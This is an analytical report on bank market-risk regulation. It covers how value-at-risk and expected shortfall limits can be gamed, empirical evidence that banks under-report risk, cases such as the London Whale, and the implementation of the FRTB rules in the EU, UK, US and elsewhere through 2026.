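| Chance of the large loss | Large loss | Gain otherwise | 97.5% ES | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 261 | 7.2 | 100 | 680 |
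| 0.1% | 2,735 | 9.8 | 100 | 7,500 |
| 0.01% | 28,170 | 12.7 | 100 | 79,000 |
| 0.001% | 290,000 | 16.1 | 100 | 840,000 |

The ES limit fails to control the size of the loss, which grows more than a thousandfold from the first row to the last, but the trader's gain only slightly more than doubles. Under the ES limit, a gain of 1,000 would require a disaster with a probability below one in 10¹⁹, and nobody could estimate the chance of such an event or pay out if it happened. Under a 99% VaR limit, the trader could make the same 1,000 by accepting a 1% chance of losing about 36,000. ES is therefore much harder to exploit in this market, even though the two limits are equally useless by the theorem's standard. It would be easier to exploit if real buyers paid more for crash protection than the Black–Scholes model implies.

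In such a market, the trader's gain becomes unlimited once buyers will pay 40 times the expected payout (one divided by 2.5%) for protection against some event. The trader can then build a trade that costs nothing and has an ES of zero, and doubling the trade doubles the gain while leaving the ES at zero. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) attributes the failure of ES to this scaling, and names the complete market as the most significant assumption in the earlier work. *A Dual Characterisation of Regulatory Arbitrage for Coherent Risk Measures* (Herdegen and Khan, 2020) found that no measure that scales with position size can rule out this kind of arbitrage in general, unless it is as strict as measuring the worst possible loss.

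Armstrong and Brigo propose a limit that penalizes losses more than proportionally, such as a cap on the average squared loss. In the table, the average squared loss rises more than tenfold with each row, so a cap of 1,000 would allow only the first trade. They prove that a trader under such a limit cannot reach unlimited expected utility, given some conditions that the Black–Scholes market meets. Basak and Shapiro's limit, which caps the market value of the losses, would also work here. The trader has no money to invest and can gain only the income from selling protection, and with the floor at zero, Basak and Shapiro's cap is also a cap on that income.

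Another remedy is to apply the limit repeatedly as the market moves. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) finds that this leads to very different results. Suppose the market falls and the chance of losing 290,000 rises from 0.001% to 1%. The trader's ES is now about 116,000, and a limit of 100 would have forced the trader to cut the position long before. Banks recalculate ES every day under the Basel rules, which is closer to repeated checks than to a single check at the start. But the trader can cut the position in time only if prices move gradually and someone is still willing to take the other side.

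Armstrong and Brigo concede that real markets are incomplete and that the infinitely bad outcomes in their theorem would in practice be "merely very bad". They argue that risk managers who rely on ES should have to explain which features of real markets make it effective. That requirement seems fair for a trader who can write contracts on remote events, but less so for one who can only buy and sell ordinary shares and bonds.

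### Choosing a favourable model

A bank can also report less risk by changing its model instead of its positions. Wang (2016), in *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, points out that ES is more exposed to this than VaR because it depends heavily on the shape the model assumes for the tail. If losses follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom but the bank uses a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the 99% VaR will be 11% too low and the 97.5% ES will be 20% too low.

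Backtesting would probably not expose the bank. Losses would exceed its reported VaR on about 1.4% of days instead of 1%. If days are independent, the bank would have a 74% chance of staying in the green zone over a year, compared with 89% for a bank with an accurate model.

When the probability of a large loss is close to the VaR threshold, understating it slightly can reduce VaR much more than ES, because VaR jumps at the threshold. In the opening example, reporting a 0.9% chance of the loss when the true chance is 1.1% would cut VaR from 1,000 to zero, but ES only from 440 to 360. The reduction in ES is roughly proportional to the misstatement, but a bank can understate the probability of a very rare event by a large factor with little risk that the data will contradict it. The remedies for VaR's failure to measure the size of losses beyond the threshold do not solve this problem. A cap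 on the average squared loss depends even more on the model's estimate of the largest losses.

### Moving the risk outside the rule

Gerding (2017) describes regulatory capital arbitrage as the use of transactions and structures that lower the effective "tax rate" of capital requirements. Splitting up a bank is one example. In the earlier case, putting two loans in separate subsidiaries saved 100 in capital. Wang proves that under VaR the saving has no limit if a bank can divide its risk as it likes and the regulator adds up the parts.

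A bank that is certain to lose 100 can reduce the sum of its subsidiaries' 99% VaRs to zero. It divides all possible outcomes into 101 equally likely groups and sets up 101 subsidiaries, each of which bears the loss in one group only. Each subsidiary then has a 0.99% chance of losing 100, so its 99% VaR is zero. The subsidiaries can also bet against one another, so that each wins a little in most cases and loses heavily in its own group. These bets can push the total VaR as far below zero as the bank chooses, although the bank as a whole still loses 100.

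Coherent measures such as ES prevent this because they are subadditive. In this example, the subsidiaries' ES figures total 4,000. A regulator could also keep VaR and apply it to the whole group.

Banks that operate in several countries could game ES in a different way. Suppose Bank Q's figures are in dollars, and a dollar is worth 0.8 euros in the 1.5% of cases where the bank has a surplus of 40 and one euro in all other cases. In euros, that surplus is 32 and the average over the worst 2.5% of cases is −4.8, so the bank fails the test it passed in dollars. It could pass by moving from a country that tests in euros to one that tests in dollars. VaR tests don't have this problem, because converting a bank's assets and debts into another currency doesn't change whether it is solvent. Koch-Medina and colleagues explain that regulators could make ES tests consistent by translating a single test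 into each currency at the exchange rate in each future state. In practice, they say, every jurisdiction applies ES in its own currency.

A bank can also move a position into the banking book, or sell it to a firm that the rule does not cover while agreeing to bear the position's losses. The trading-book calculation then omits the position, whether it uses value-at-risk or expected shortfall. Only rules about what a bank must include, such as the 2016 limits on switching between the books, can prevent this.

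## What bank data and investigations show about reported risk

Nearly all the evidence on whether banks understate their risk concerns VaR. Few banks have had to hold capital based on ES, so researchers have had almost no reported ES to compare with losses. Even the European Banking Authority's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) compares banks' VaR and stressed VaR. The VaR record is still relevant to ES because a bank computes both from the same model of its losses. If the model underestimates volatility by a fifth, both figures are a fifth too low. But the record can't show whether banks take less tail risk when their capital requirements are based on ES.

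### Too few exceptions before the crisis

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, were the first to compare banks' own VaR figures with their trading results, and they found the figures too cautious. They used daily data from six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. If the banks' 99% VaRs had been accurate, losses would have exceeded them on about 36 of the combined 3,640 trading days, but this happened on only 16. At four of the six banks, the average VaR was between 1.6 and more than three times the loss that was actually exceeded on 1% of days.

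Fourteen of the 16 exceptions fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. Losses exceeded VaR on 3.6% of days in those three months and on 0.06% of days in the rest of the sample. At some banks, the average exception exceeded VaR by more than two standard deviations of the bank's daily results, which would almost never happen if losses were normally distributed.

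Canadian banks reported their risk even more cautiously. Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, extracted daily data from the annual reports of the country's six largest banks. They found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, whereas an accurate VaR would have produced 74. They estimate that the banks overstated their VaR by 19% to 79%.

A higher VaR means a higher capital requirement, so these results seem to contradict the idea that banks understate their risk. Part of the explanation is that the trading profits in the US data included fees, which arrive on most days and offset small losses, while the VaR covered only changes in the value of positions. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average daily profit from its results, the exception rate rose to about 1%. Three banks with less modelling experience still had far too few exceptions.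 Several of the most cautious banks also computed a separate VaR for each group of positions and added them up, which ignores the benefit of diversification. Banks were also penalised for too many exceptions but not for too few, which gave them another reason to be cautious.

Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models against profits that included fees and intraday trading. They concluded that this could lead supervisors to accept faulty models and could significantly reduce capital requirements. The current backtest excludes fees.

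Berkowitz and O'Brien also tested the banks' models against a much simpler one. They used a GARCH model, in which a large gain or loss today raises tomorrow's volatility forecast, and fitted it only to each bank's past daily results. It used no data on the bank's current holdings, while the banks' own systems tracked tens of thousands of positions. Yet the simple model had 43 exceptions, not far above the expected 36, and its largest misses were about as big as those of the banks' models even though its average VaR was lower at five of the six banks. It did better because it reacted faster. In the 1998 crisis, its VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own figures moved by between −20% and +30%. The comparison slightly favors the simple model, because about a quarter of its forecasts were for days that the researchers had also used to fit it.

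Regulation contributed to the slow reaction, because the one-year minimum for data kept models from responding quickly when a calm period ended.

### Too many exceptions from 2007 to 2009

The same pattern returned on a larger scale in the financial crisis. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s through the crisis, which it dates from June 2007. Before then, most of the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaR was roughly twice the loss that marked the worst 1% of days. During the crisis, three banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. A rate of 10% means about 25 exceptions a year, and ten are enough to put a bank in the red zone.

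At the two worst banks, the average VaR during the crisis was no more than 30% of the loss exceeded on only 1% of days. Even after being tripled, as the capital rule required, it would have been smaller than that loss.

Most of the five banks used historical simulation, with an average of about three years of data, and they added new market data with an average delay of about a month. In mid-2007 their models therefore drew mainly on calm years. The banks' profits and losses swung from day to day and week to week, but their VaR figures changed mostly over periods longer than a quarter. At three of the banks, a higher VaR was still followed by larger gains and losses the next day, even during the crisis, but at the other two it was not.

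Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found the same swing in a broader sample of 16 commercial banks from the United States, Canada and Europe. A 99% VaR should produce 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. The banks averaged 0.09 per quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013.

| Source | Banks and period | Share of days with an exception (1% expected) |
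|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz and O'Brien | Six US banks, 1998–2000 | 0.4% |
| Berkowitz and O'Brien | The same banks, August–October 1998 | 3.6% |
| Perignon and colleagues | Six Canadian banks, 1999–2005 | 0.03% |
| O'Brien and Szerszen | Five US banks, from June 2007 | 2.7% to 10% |
| Begley and colleagues | 16 banks, 2002–06 | 0.1% |
| Begley and colleagues | 16 banks, 2007–09 | 2.4% |
| Begley and colleagues | 16 banks, 2010–13 | 0.2% |

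Over the full twelve years, the 16 banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected from an accurate model. Four of the five US banks would also have passed a test of their overall exception rate from the early 2000s to the end of the crisis. The long-run average was about right only because the models were too cautious in quiet years and far too optimistic in the crisis. Data that run past the crisis can therefore still make banks look too cautious. Tran, Gilder and Joseph studied seven banks from 2001 to 2014 in *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis* and concluded that internal models tend to overstate VaR.

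O'Brien and Szerszen also provide rare direct evidence on ES, which they estimated from the banks' past results using a GARCH model with a separate formula for the extreme tail. Before the crisis, their estimates were reasonably close to the average loss on days with an exception. During the crisis, the estimates were imprecise and too low. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the GARCH model, but it also fits Yamai and Yoshiba's warning that ES needs more data than VaR. The estimates were not the banks' own figures, and the researchers did not calibrate them to a period of stress, which the Basel rules now require. Still, the results suggest that without that calibration, ES would have failed in 2007 much as VaR did.

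### Under-reporting when capital is scarce

A model built in good faith on data from a calm period would also produce a surge in exceptions during a crisis, so the surge alone doesn't show that banks deliberately underreported risk. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues looked at when each bank's exceptions occurred. A bank that reports a low VaR reduces its capital requirement now but risks a higher multiplier later. That trade is most attractive when the bank is short of capital, because raising more is then expensive and conditions may have improved by the time the higher multiplier applies.

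Their test relies on an accurate VaR having the same rate of exceptions however much risk the bank takes. The researchers related the number of exceptions in each quarter to the bank's equity-to-assets ratio at the start of that quarter. They compared each bank with its own average and removed the effect of anything that hit all the banks in the same quarter, such as a market crash.

When a bank's equity ratio was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low. A rough check gives a similar figure. Adding 1.17 to the expected 0.63 gives 1.8 exceptions in 63 days, or 2.9% of days, and if losses are normally distributed, a VaR that is exceeded this often is 18% too low. Understating VaR by a fifth also reduces the capital charge based on it by a fifth. In 2008 that charge averaged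 $1.67 billion at the sample banks, about 4% of their core capital and half of their dividend payments.

This test can't exclude an innocent explanation. A bank may lose money, and therefore equity, because its model omits a risk. If the model is still wrong in the next quarter, the bank will have more exceptions without anyone intending it. Begley and colleagues think this is unlikely at large, sophisticated banks that update their models regularly, but the two US banks whose VaR barely moved during the crisis show that it can happen.

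A second test therefore used the boundary between the green and amber zones. A bank with up to three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone, so it has a strong reason to be careful. A bank with four or more can expect to be in the amber zone and face extra scrutiny anyway, so it has less to lose from another exception. Model quality should not change abruptly at that boundary. Banks below it averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 for banks above it.

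This second test has two weaknesses. Only 24 observations lie in the amber group, against 392 in the green group, and exceptions cluster when markets are volatile, so a bank that has just had five is likely to have more whatever its incentives. The comparison across the boundary is more informative. Low equity was associated with a larger increase in exceptions above the boundary than below it, and this difference grew as the researchers narrowed the sample to banks close to the boundary. In the full sample, though, the difference narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

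The other results fit the incentive. The effect was larger at banks with bigger trading operations, which save more by under-reporting, and after a fall in the bank's share price, when selling new shares costs more. It appeared mostly in quarters when the whole banking system was under stress. In the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers failed, a bank with an equity ratio one standard deviation lower had 4.35 more exceptions. When equity was low, reported VaR also responded less to past market volatility, which suggests that banks used their freedom to choose volatility estimates.

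Two related papers support this reading. Sizova found evidence of under-reporting in a larger data set. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova looked at the methods banks chose, such as the type of simulation and the length of the data history, and found that banks with little equity chose less conservative ones. A supervisor could have approved each of those methods, so a bank may be able to lower its reported risk without breaking any rule.

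Intent is hard to prove from data like these, but the pattern is a problem for regulators whatever the cause, because reported VaR was least reliable at weakly capitalized banks during a crisis.

### A cleaner test from credit risk

The strongest evidence that incentives bias risk models comes from loans, a different kind of risk. Since 2007, banks with approved models have been able to base the capital for a loan partly on their own estimate of the probability that the borrower will default within a year. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied this approach in Germany, where the central bank keeps a register of loans of €1.5 million or more. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted it.

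Those 45 banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. During the transition, two banks could lend to the same company and both estimate its probability of default, while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not, although both measured the same probability. For a typical borrower, a gap of that size reduces the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

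The estimates used to set capital requirements were also too low compared with actual default rates. Behn and colleagues calculate that using the actual rates would have raised the banks' capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks charged higher interest on the same loans, so they seem to have known that the loans were risky. The gap between estimated and actual default rates was larger at banks that were short of capital and where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs.

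The gap was largest in new lending. For loans that banks made in the year after the reform, the estimates fell short of actual default rates in 2010 by about one percentage point more than for loans made the year before. When a bank moved an existing borrower to the new approach, its estimate of that borrower's risk did not change significantly, so banks were not simply lowering their existing estimates. Behn and colleagues compare the loss of accuracy to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. A model that predicted defaults well on past loans became less accurate once a low prediction made a loan cheaper to fund.

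Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, made a similar comparison in loan syndicates, where several banks jointly lend to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the shared loan.

Trading risk is harder to compare this directly, because two banks seldom hold the same portfolio. The bias could also be smaller for trading risk, partly because banks can check a trading model against results every day, while a one-year default estimate may take years to prove wrong. But for losses that occur once in a decade, a trading model is much closer to a default estimate in how long it takes to check.

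### Identical portfolios, different answers

In 2012 and 2013, to compare banks that held different portfolios, the Basel Committee asked each bank to run the same hypothetical positions through its own models. Because the positions were the same, any difference in the results had to come from the models or from the rules that national supervisors applied to them.

The first round had 15 banks and mostly simple positions. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributes about a quarter of the variation in one diversified portfolio to supervisors setting higher capital multipliers for some banks than for others. The committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) covers the second round, which had 17 banks from nine countries and more complex positions. Supervisors visited six of the banks. The report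 gives the capital each bank would have needed for two large combined portfolios.

| | Simpler positions only | All positions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest requirement | €8.6 million | €6.3 million |
| Highest requirement | €18.5 million | €19.7 million |
| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 24% | 26% |
| The same share if every multiplier were 3 | 26% | 30% |

One bank would thus have needed more than three times as much capital as another for the same positions. The Committee concluded that the vast majority of the variation came from choices the rules left to banks. The multipliers set by supervisors did not account for most of it. In the first round, setting every multiplier to three reduced the standard deviation from 31% of the mean to 23%. In the second round, the same adjustment slightly widened the spread, partly because supervisors had by then brought their multipliers closer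 together.

The most important choices for VaR were the length of the data history, including how heavily to weight recent days, and the way a bank combined broad market risk with risks specific to one company. When the Committee recalculated each bank's VaR using the same data period, scaling and percentile method, about a third of the variation disappeared. The rest came from differences in the gains and losses that each bank's model calculated for the positions. A regulator can set the data period by rule, but it is much harder to make every bank value a complicated position in the same way.

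Diversification was another large source of disagreement between banks. On the portfolio with all positions, their VaR and stressed VaR models reduced the sum of the separate risks by between 60% and 87%. If the separate risks added up to 100, one bank would report 40 and another 13. If each bank got credit for only half of its reduction, as the 2016 rules allow across the five classes of risk, they would report 70 and 56.5. This much smaller gap makes the crude one-half weight look more sensible than it did on statistical grounds alone. But within each class, banks still use their own correlations.

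The separate model for defaults and downgrades used a 99.9% confidence level, and banks' results from it had varied widely in the first round. When the banks reran it at the lower level that applies to VaR, the results for the largest portfolio were not materially different. Correlations and default probabilities mattered more than the confidence level, which casts doubt on the idea that a more extreme level makes banks' estimates less consistent.

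Ten banks also modelled complex credit positions, mostly left over from before 2008. The figure that varied most between banks came from the standardised charge, which served as a floor for the model. Banks calculated that charge from their own estimates of default probabilities and losses, so the floor depended on the same kind of judgement it was meant to limit. A floor makes banks' figures more consistent only if the regulator sets its inputs.

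The exercise covered only seventeen banks, too few to rank the causes of the variation with much confidence. It also used hypothetical positions, which show how far answers could differ, not how far real capital requirements did. The Committee did not try to decide which answer was right, and it could not detect bias, because banks knew that supervisors would compare their results and no capital depended on them. Still, the results show how much room a bank had to produce a lower figure if it wanted one. The Basel Committee used them in its October 2013 proposals, which specified how to choose a stressed period and gave more guidance on scaling losses to longer horizons. The same package proposed replacing VaR with ES, but the tighter modelling rules, rather than that change, addressed the variation.

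### The London Whale

A case at JPMorgan shows how quickly a new model can change a reported figure. The bank's chief investment office, which invested its surplus deposits, built up a very large position in credit derivatives. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, who traded the position, the London Whale. In January 2012, while the office was over its VaR limit, the bank introduced a new VaR model that cut the office's reported VaR by about half. A US Senate subcommittee described these events in a 2013 report. The bank returned to the old model in May. Begley and colleagues put the trading loss at about $6.2 billion. By comparison, the largest VaR-based capital charge in 2008 at any of their 16 banks was $4.6 billion.

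Backtesting would have exposed such a change, but slowly. Suppose the old VaR was accurate and losses were normally distributed. Halving the VaR would then raise exceptions from 1% of days to about 12%. Under the current rules, a trading desk can no longer use its model after its thirteenth exception within a year, which would take about five months at that rate. The bank had gone back to its old model by then. Backtesting the whole bank could take even longer to expose the change, because profits elsewhere can offset one office's losses.

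Switching to ES would not have prevented this either, because a model that halves every estimated loss also halves ES. It might have helped to require that limits be measured with the old model until someone independent of the traders had checked the new one, especially when changing models would end a breach.

### March 2020

The next widespread failure came in March 2020, when the pandemic hit financial markets and many banks had a run of exceptions at once. Under the rules then in force, if a bank went from four exceptions to ten, its multiplier rose from three to four and it needed a third more capital for the same VaR. VaR was also rising, and supervisors gave banks relief from the effect of the exceptions.

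There was a good case for doing so. When losses exceed VaR at many banks in the same weeks, counting those losses does little to identify which banks have bad models. Raising capital requirements during a crash may also push banks to sell assets, which drives prices down further.

But relief also weakens the deterrent against under-reporting. In Begley and colleagues' data, under-reporting seems to have been worst during crises, which is also when exceptions accumulate and trigger the penalty. A bank that expects supervisors to waive the penalty in the next crisis has less reason to report its risk honestly beforehand. Supervisors could try to excuse only the exceptions that a sound model would also have had, but they would then have to judge each model separately, which the fixed zones were supposed to make unnecessary.

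The Risk.net article *FRTB comes too late for Covid crisis* discussed what would have happened if the new rules, known as the FRTB (fundamental review of the trading book), had already applied. ES would have ended the duplication between VaR and stressed VaR. Backtesting would still have been a problem because it would have used a VaR based on recent data, which in March 2020 came mostly from a calm year.

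## How the reform fared in national law, 2016 to 2026

The January 2016 standard was due to take effect before markets crashed in March 2020, but by the end of that month its start date had been postponed twice. The first delay came from faults in the text. Banks argued that the profit-and-loss attribution test was too hard and would push many trading desks onto the regulator's formula, as Risk.net reported in *Basel to scrap automatic fails for P&L test*. In December 2017 the governors and supervisors who oversee the Basel Committee asked it to review the standard. The Committee proposed an amber zone for desks that narrowly missed the pass mark, and included one in the corrected version of January 2019. The second delay came with the pandemic, when the governors and supervisors postponed the start by another year on 27 March 2020. The Committee's chapter on expected shortfall (ES) therefore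 gives a start date of 1 January 2023.

The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States also missed that date. Canada and Japan had implemented the standard by June 2024, according to the memorandum accompanying *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026).

| Jurisdiction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Canada, Japan | In force |
| European Union | Applies from January 2027, with relief until the end of 2029 |
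| United Kingdom | Standardised approach from 2027, ES-based models from 2028 |
| United States | Final vote scheduled for 10 December 2026 |

### Waiting for the United States

The EU brought the standard into law in two steps. From 2019 its legislation provided for banks to report the new figures to supervisors, while their capital requirements still depended on the old ones. A 2024 law made the new rules binding from January 2025 but required the Commission, the EU's executive, to monitor what other countries did. If they deviated significantly from the standard, the Commission could postpone the start by up to two years and soften the requirements for up to three. The reason was competition between banks that sell the same derivatives across borders. A bank that needs more capital for a trade has to charge more for it or accept a lower return.

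In July 2024 the Commission used the clause to postpone the rules to January 2026, mainly because the United States had neither implemented the standard nor made clear when it would. In June 2025 it postponed them again, to January 2027. The clause allowed no further postponement, so on 4 June 2026 the Commission adopted softer requirements for the full three years permitted.

The UK waited for similar reasons. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, delayed its whole package of Basel rules until January 2027 to let American plans become clearer. That July it proposed delaying the rules for the new internal models until January 2028.

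Competition doesn't explain every delay. Canada and Japan went ahead without the United States, and the American delay had domestic causes. The first US proposal (Federal Register, 2023) failed because Congress, the banking industry and Federal Reserve governors opposed it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). The Commission asserts that European banks would lose business by going first, but doesn't estimate how much. Still, once the United States, the largest market, had no start date, other jurisdictions with big trading banks had a reason to wait, much as an AI developer might hesitate to accept a limit its rivals have not accepted.

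Competition also affected the content of the rules. The European Commission wrote its 2026 amendments to match deviations it had found in other jurisdictions or thought "extremely likely" there. Europe therefore relaxed some rules in response to foreign relaxations that were not yet final.

### A multiplier that restores the old requirement

The most important of the EU's amendments is a multiplier for banks whose market risk requirement would rise under the new rules. Each bank that chooses to use it calculates its own:

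$$m = \frac{K_{old}}{K_{new}} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad m \times K_{new} = K_{old}$$

*K*_old is the bank's requirement under Basel 2.5, and *K*_new is its requirement under the new rules after the other relief measures. If the old rules require 100 and the new ones 130, the multiplier is 0.77 and the bank's requirement stays at 100. The bank recalculates the multiplier every three months. A bank whose requirement falls under the new rules doesn't need the multiplier and keeps the reduction.

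For a bank with internal models, the old requirement is based on value-at-risk (VaR). So until the end of 2029, ES can reduce a European bank's requirement but can raise it only between one recalculation and the next. Banks with positions like portfolio B, with its rare loss of 200, were the reason for changing the measure, and this limit matters most for them. ES would raise their charge, but the multiplier would then cancel the increase.

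A bank that uses the multiplier must keep reporting its requirement under the old rules, and it needs the new figure to calculate the ratio. As a side effect, supervisors will see both results for the same portfolios every quarter. Almost nobody has had that comparison until now, and it could show which kinds of trading face stricter treatment under ES.

Several of the other measures make internal models easier to use:

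- A trading desk that fails the attribution test may keep its model. Banks still run the test, but only for monitoring.
- A risk factor needs just two verifiable prices a year to enter the ES calculation, instead of at least 24. In exchange, its liquidity horizon becomes 250 days divided by the number of prices, rounded up to the next standard horizon.
- Banks may calculate the figures weekly instead of daily.
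- In the model for default risk, governments whose debt carries no charge under the standardised approach get a default probability of zero.

The second of these replaces a pass-or-fail cutoff with a gradual adjustment. A risk factor with ten prices a year drops out of the model under the Basel standard but stays in under the EU rule, with a horizon of 40 days (250 divided by 10 is 25, and the next standard horizon is 40). If it would otherwise have had a ten-day horizon, its measured risk doubles. That seems a better way to treat scarce data than a single pass mark, although a handful of prices a year reveals very little about the tail.

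The last measure is harder to defend as risk measurement. Banks with models had to assume at least a small chance that any government would default, so they could need more capital than banks using the formula, which assigns no default risk to highly rated governments. The Commission removed the difference by lowering the model's figure.

The standardised approach gets some relief as well. The Commission cut its main component by 10% for the same three years.

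### The American version

On 19 March 2026 the three US banking agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and published a new one that keeps ES. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) lists the replacement of the VaR-based measure with an ES-based one among the main features of the market risk rules. The standardised approach would serve as "a credible fallback", according to the summary in *Bulletin 2026-9* (2026) from the OCC, which supervises national banks.

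The tests around ES change more. The US proposal drops the Spearman correlation from the attribution test, and for the first three years a desk that fails the remaining test faces no automatic consequence, as the data company LSEG explains in *Regulators reassessing the FRTB Internal Models Approach*. Dropping the correlation weakens the test even after those three years, because the remaining measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, ignores which result belongs to which day. A risk model that produced profits and losses of the right sizes on the wrong days could therefore pass.

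Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the other changes since 2023. Banks could assume zero correlation between some non-modellable risk factors. In the earlier example, this would cut the combined charge from 5.8 to 5 if both factors qualified. Banks could also count diversification between desks that use models and those that use the formula.

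In certain circumstances, the agencies would also cap the requirement under internal models at the standardised result. The cap removes a penalty on banks whose models estimate more risk than the formula. But where it applies, ES can only lower a bank's requirement, so the American cap has much the same effect as the European multiplier, although the cap is based on the new formula and the multiplier on the old rules.

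The proposal would still raise requirements for trading. The agencies' estimates cover the nine holding companies in their top two regulatory categories, which include the eight US banks classed as systemically important worldwide. Risk-weighted assets for market risk at these companies would rise by about a fifth, from $453 billion to $546 billion. The total for trading-related activities, which also includes operational risk and the risk that derivatives lose value when a counterparty's credit weakens, would rise by 31%. But the companies' overall requirement for the highest-quality capital would fall by 4.8% once the agencies also changed the stress tests and the surcharge for systemically important banks. The rules would cover fewer smaller banks because the threshold for trading assets and liabilities would rise from $1 billion to $5 billion, though they would also cover any bank whose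 trading activity is at least 10% of its total assets.

Only one Federal Reserve governor voted against the proposals in March. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified about completing the rules, and EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that the central bank was preparing to finalise them. Gayed's investment newsletter *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026) cites an official notice that the board will vote on 10 December 2026. The March text did not propose a start date, so even if the board approves the rules, ES may not enter American capital requirements soon.

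### The retreat from internal models

While governments delayed, banks lost interest in the internal models approach, the part of the standard that uses ES. For *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book: Internal Models Approach Adoption*, ISDA and the accounting firm EY (2024) interviewed the executives responsible for the new rules at 26 global banks, 24 of which used internal models under Basel 2.5. When the Committee first consulted in 2012, most banks with models intended to keep them for the same share of their trading. By 2024 many planned to move entirely to the standardised approach. Those keeping models expected to use them for 15% to 40% of the trading book, compared with an average of 85% under Basel 2.5.

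The most common complaint was cost. A bank that wants to use a model must still run the standardised approach across its whole trading book, and it usually keeps its old VaR system for daily risk management, so the model adds a third set of calculations. Several banks had started early and spent heavily, but they moved the staff and money elsewhere as the deadlines slipped, so the delays contributed to the retreat.

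The data test added to the cost. A bank has to collect or buy enough real prices for every risk factor it wants in the model, so two banks with identical positions can face different requirements because one has better access to prices. Banks had expected data companies to pool and sell prices, but this had not happened on the scale they hoped for. The European Commission attributes the shortage to the delays and to how few banks are adopting models. Data companies therefore have little reason to improve the data until more banks adopt models, but few banks will adopt them until the data improve.

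Banks also feared losing approval after paying for it. They thought well-hedged portfolios of simple instruments were especially likely to fail the attribution test. When a position and its hedge nearly cancel out, the daily profit or loss is small, so a trivial mismatch, such as two systems using different holiday calendars, can dominate it. A desk that failed might immediately need much more capital. Most jurisdictions also set a minimum share of desks that must use models, usually 10% but as high as 50%, so a few failures could make a bank lose permission to use models on any desk.

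The output floor gave some banks a reason not to use a trading-book model, even one that worked perfectly, because the floor applies to the whole bank rather than to the trading book alone. Suppose a bank's loans produce risk-weighted assets of 900 under the standardised approach and 600 under its own models, and its trading book produces 100 and 60. The standardised total is 1,000, so the floor, at 72.5%, is 725. With models for both, the bank's own total is 660. Without the trading model, it is 700. Both totals are below the floor, so the bank must use 725 either way, and the trading model's reduction of 40 makes no difference. At a bank with few modelled loans, the floor would not bind and the full reduction would count, so this objection applies mainly to big lenders.

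ISDA represents the industry, and its study reports what banks said they planned. The banks were lobbying for easier rules at the time, so they had an incentive to say that the test was driving them away. The study ends with a list of requests, and regulators in Europe and the United States have since met several of them, at least in part.

| Banks' request in 2024 | EU regulation of June 2026 | US proposal of March 2026 |
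|---|---|---|
| Use the attribution test only for monitoring | Until the end of 2029 | No automatic consequences for three years |
| Ease the treatment of risk factors with few prices | Two prices a year are enough, with a longer horizon | More diversification for some factors |
| Cap modelled capital at the standardised result | Multiplier tied to Basel 2.5 instead | In certain circumstances |

But the retreat did happen. The Commission, which has its own information from supervisors, also describes worldwide adoption of the new models as very limited.

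The Japanese investment bank Nomura did adopt the models. Risk.net's coverage under the heading *Expected shortfall* reports that they cut the bank's capital requirement by 33% on their debut, but that the ES charge for interest rate desks ranged from ¥23 billion to ¥41 billion within a single quarter. The desks' positions may also have changed, so the range can't be taken as a measure of estimation error. Whatever the cause, an unstable requirement is expensive for a bank because it has to be ready to meet the higher figure.

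### Failure or success

One can read this record as a failure. The Committee spent years choosing, calibrating and defending ES, yet ES calculations may never set the capital for most trading at large banks. Banks told ISDA that they would keep using measures such as VaR for daily risk management, partly because VaR is easier to interpret.

Letting banks choose which desks use models makes the problem worse. A bank gains most by nominating desks whose modelled capital requirement is well below the standardised one. A desk that sells insurance against rare events should have a high expected shortfall, so the bank would be unlikely to nominate it early. Expected shortfall would then apply mostly to desks where it lowers the capital requirement, and seldom to the positions whose risk VaR had missed.

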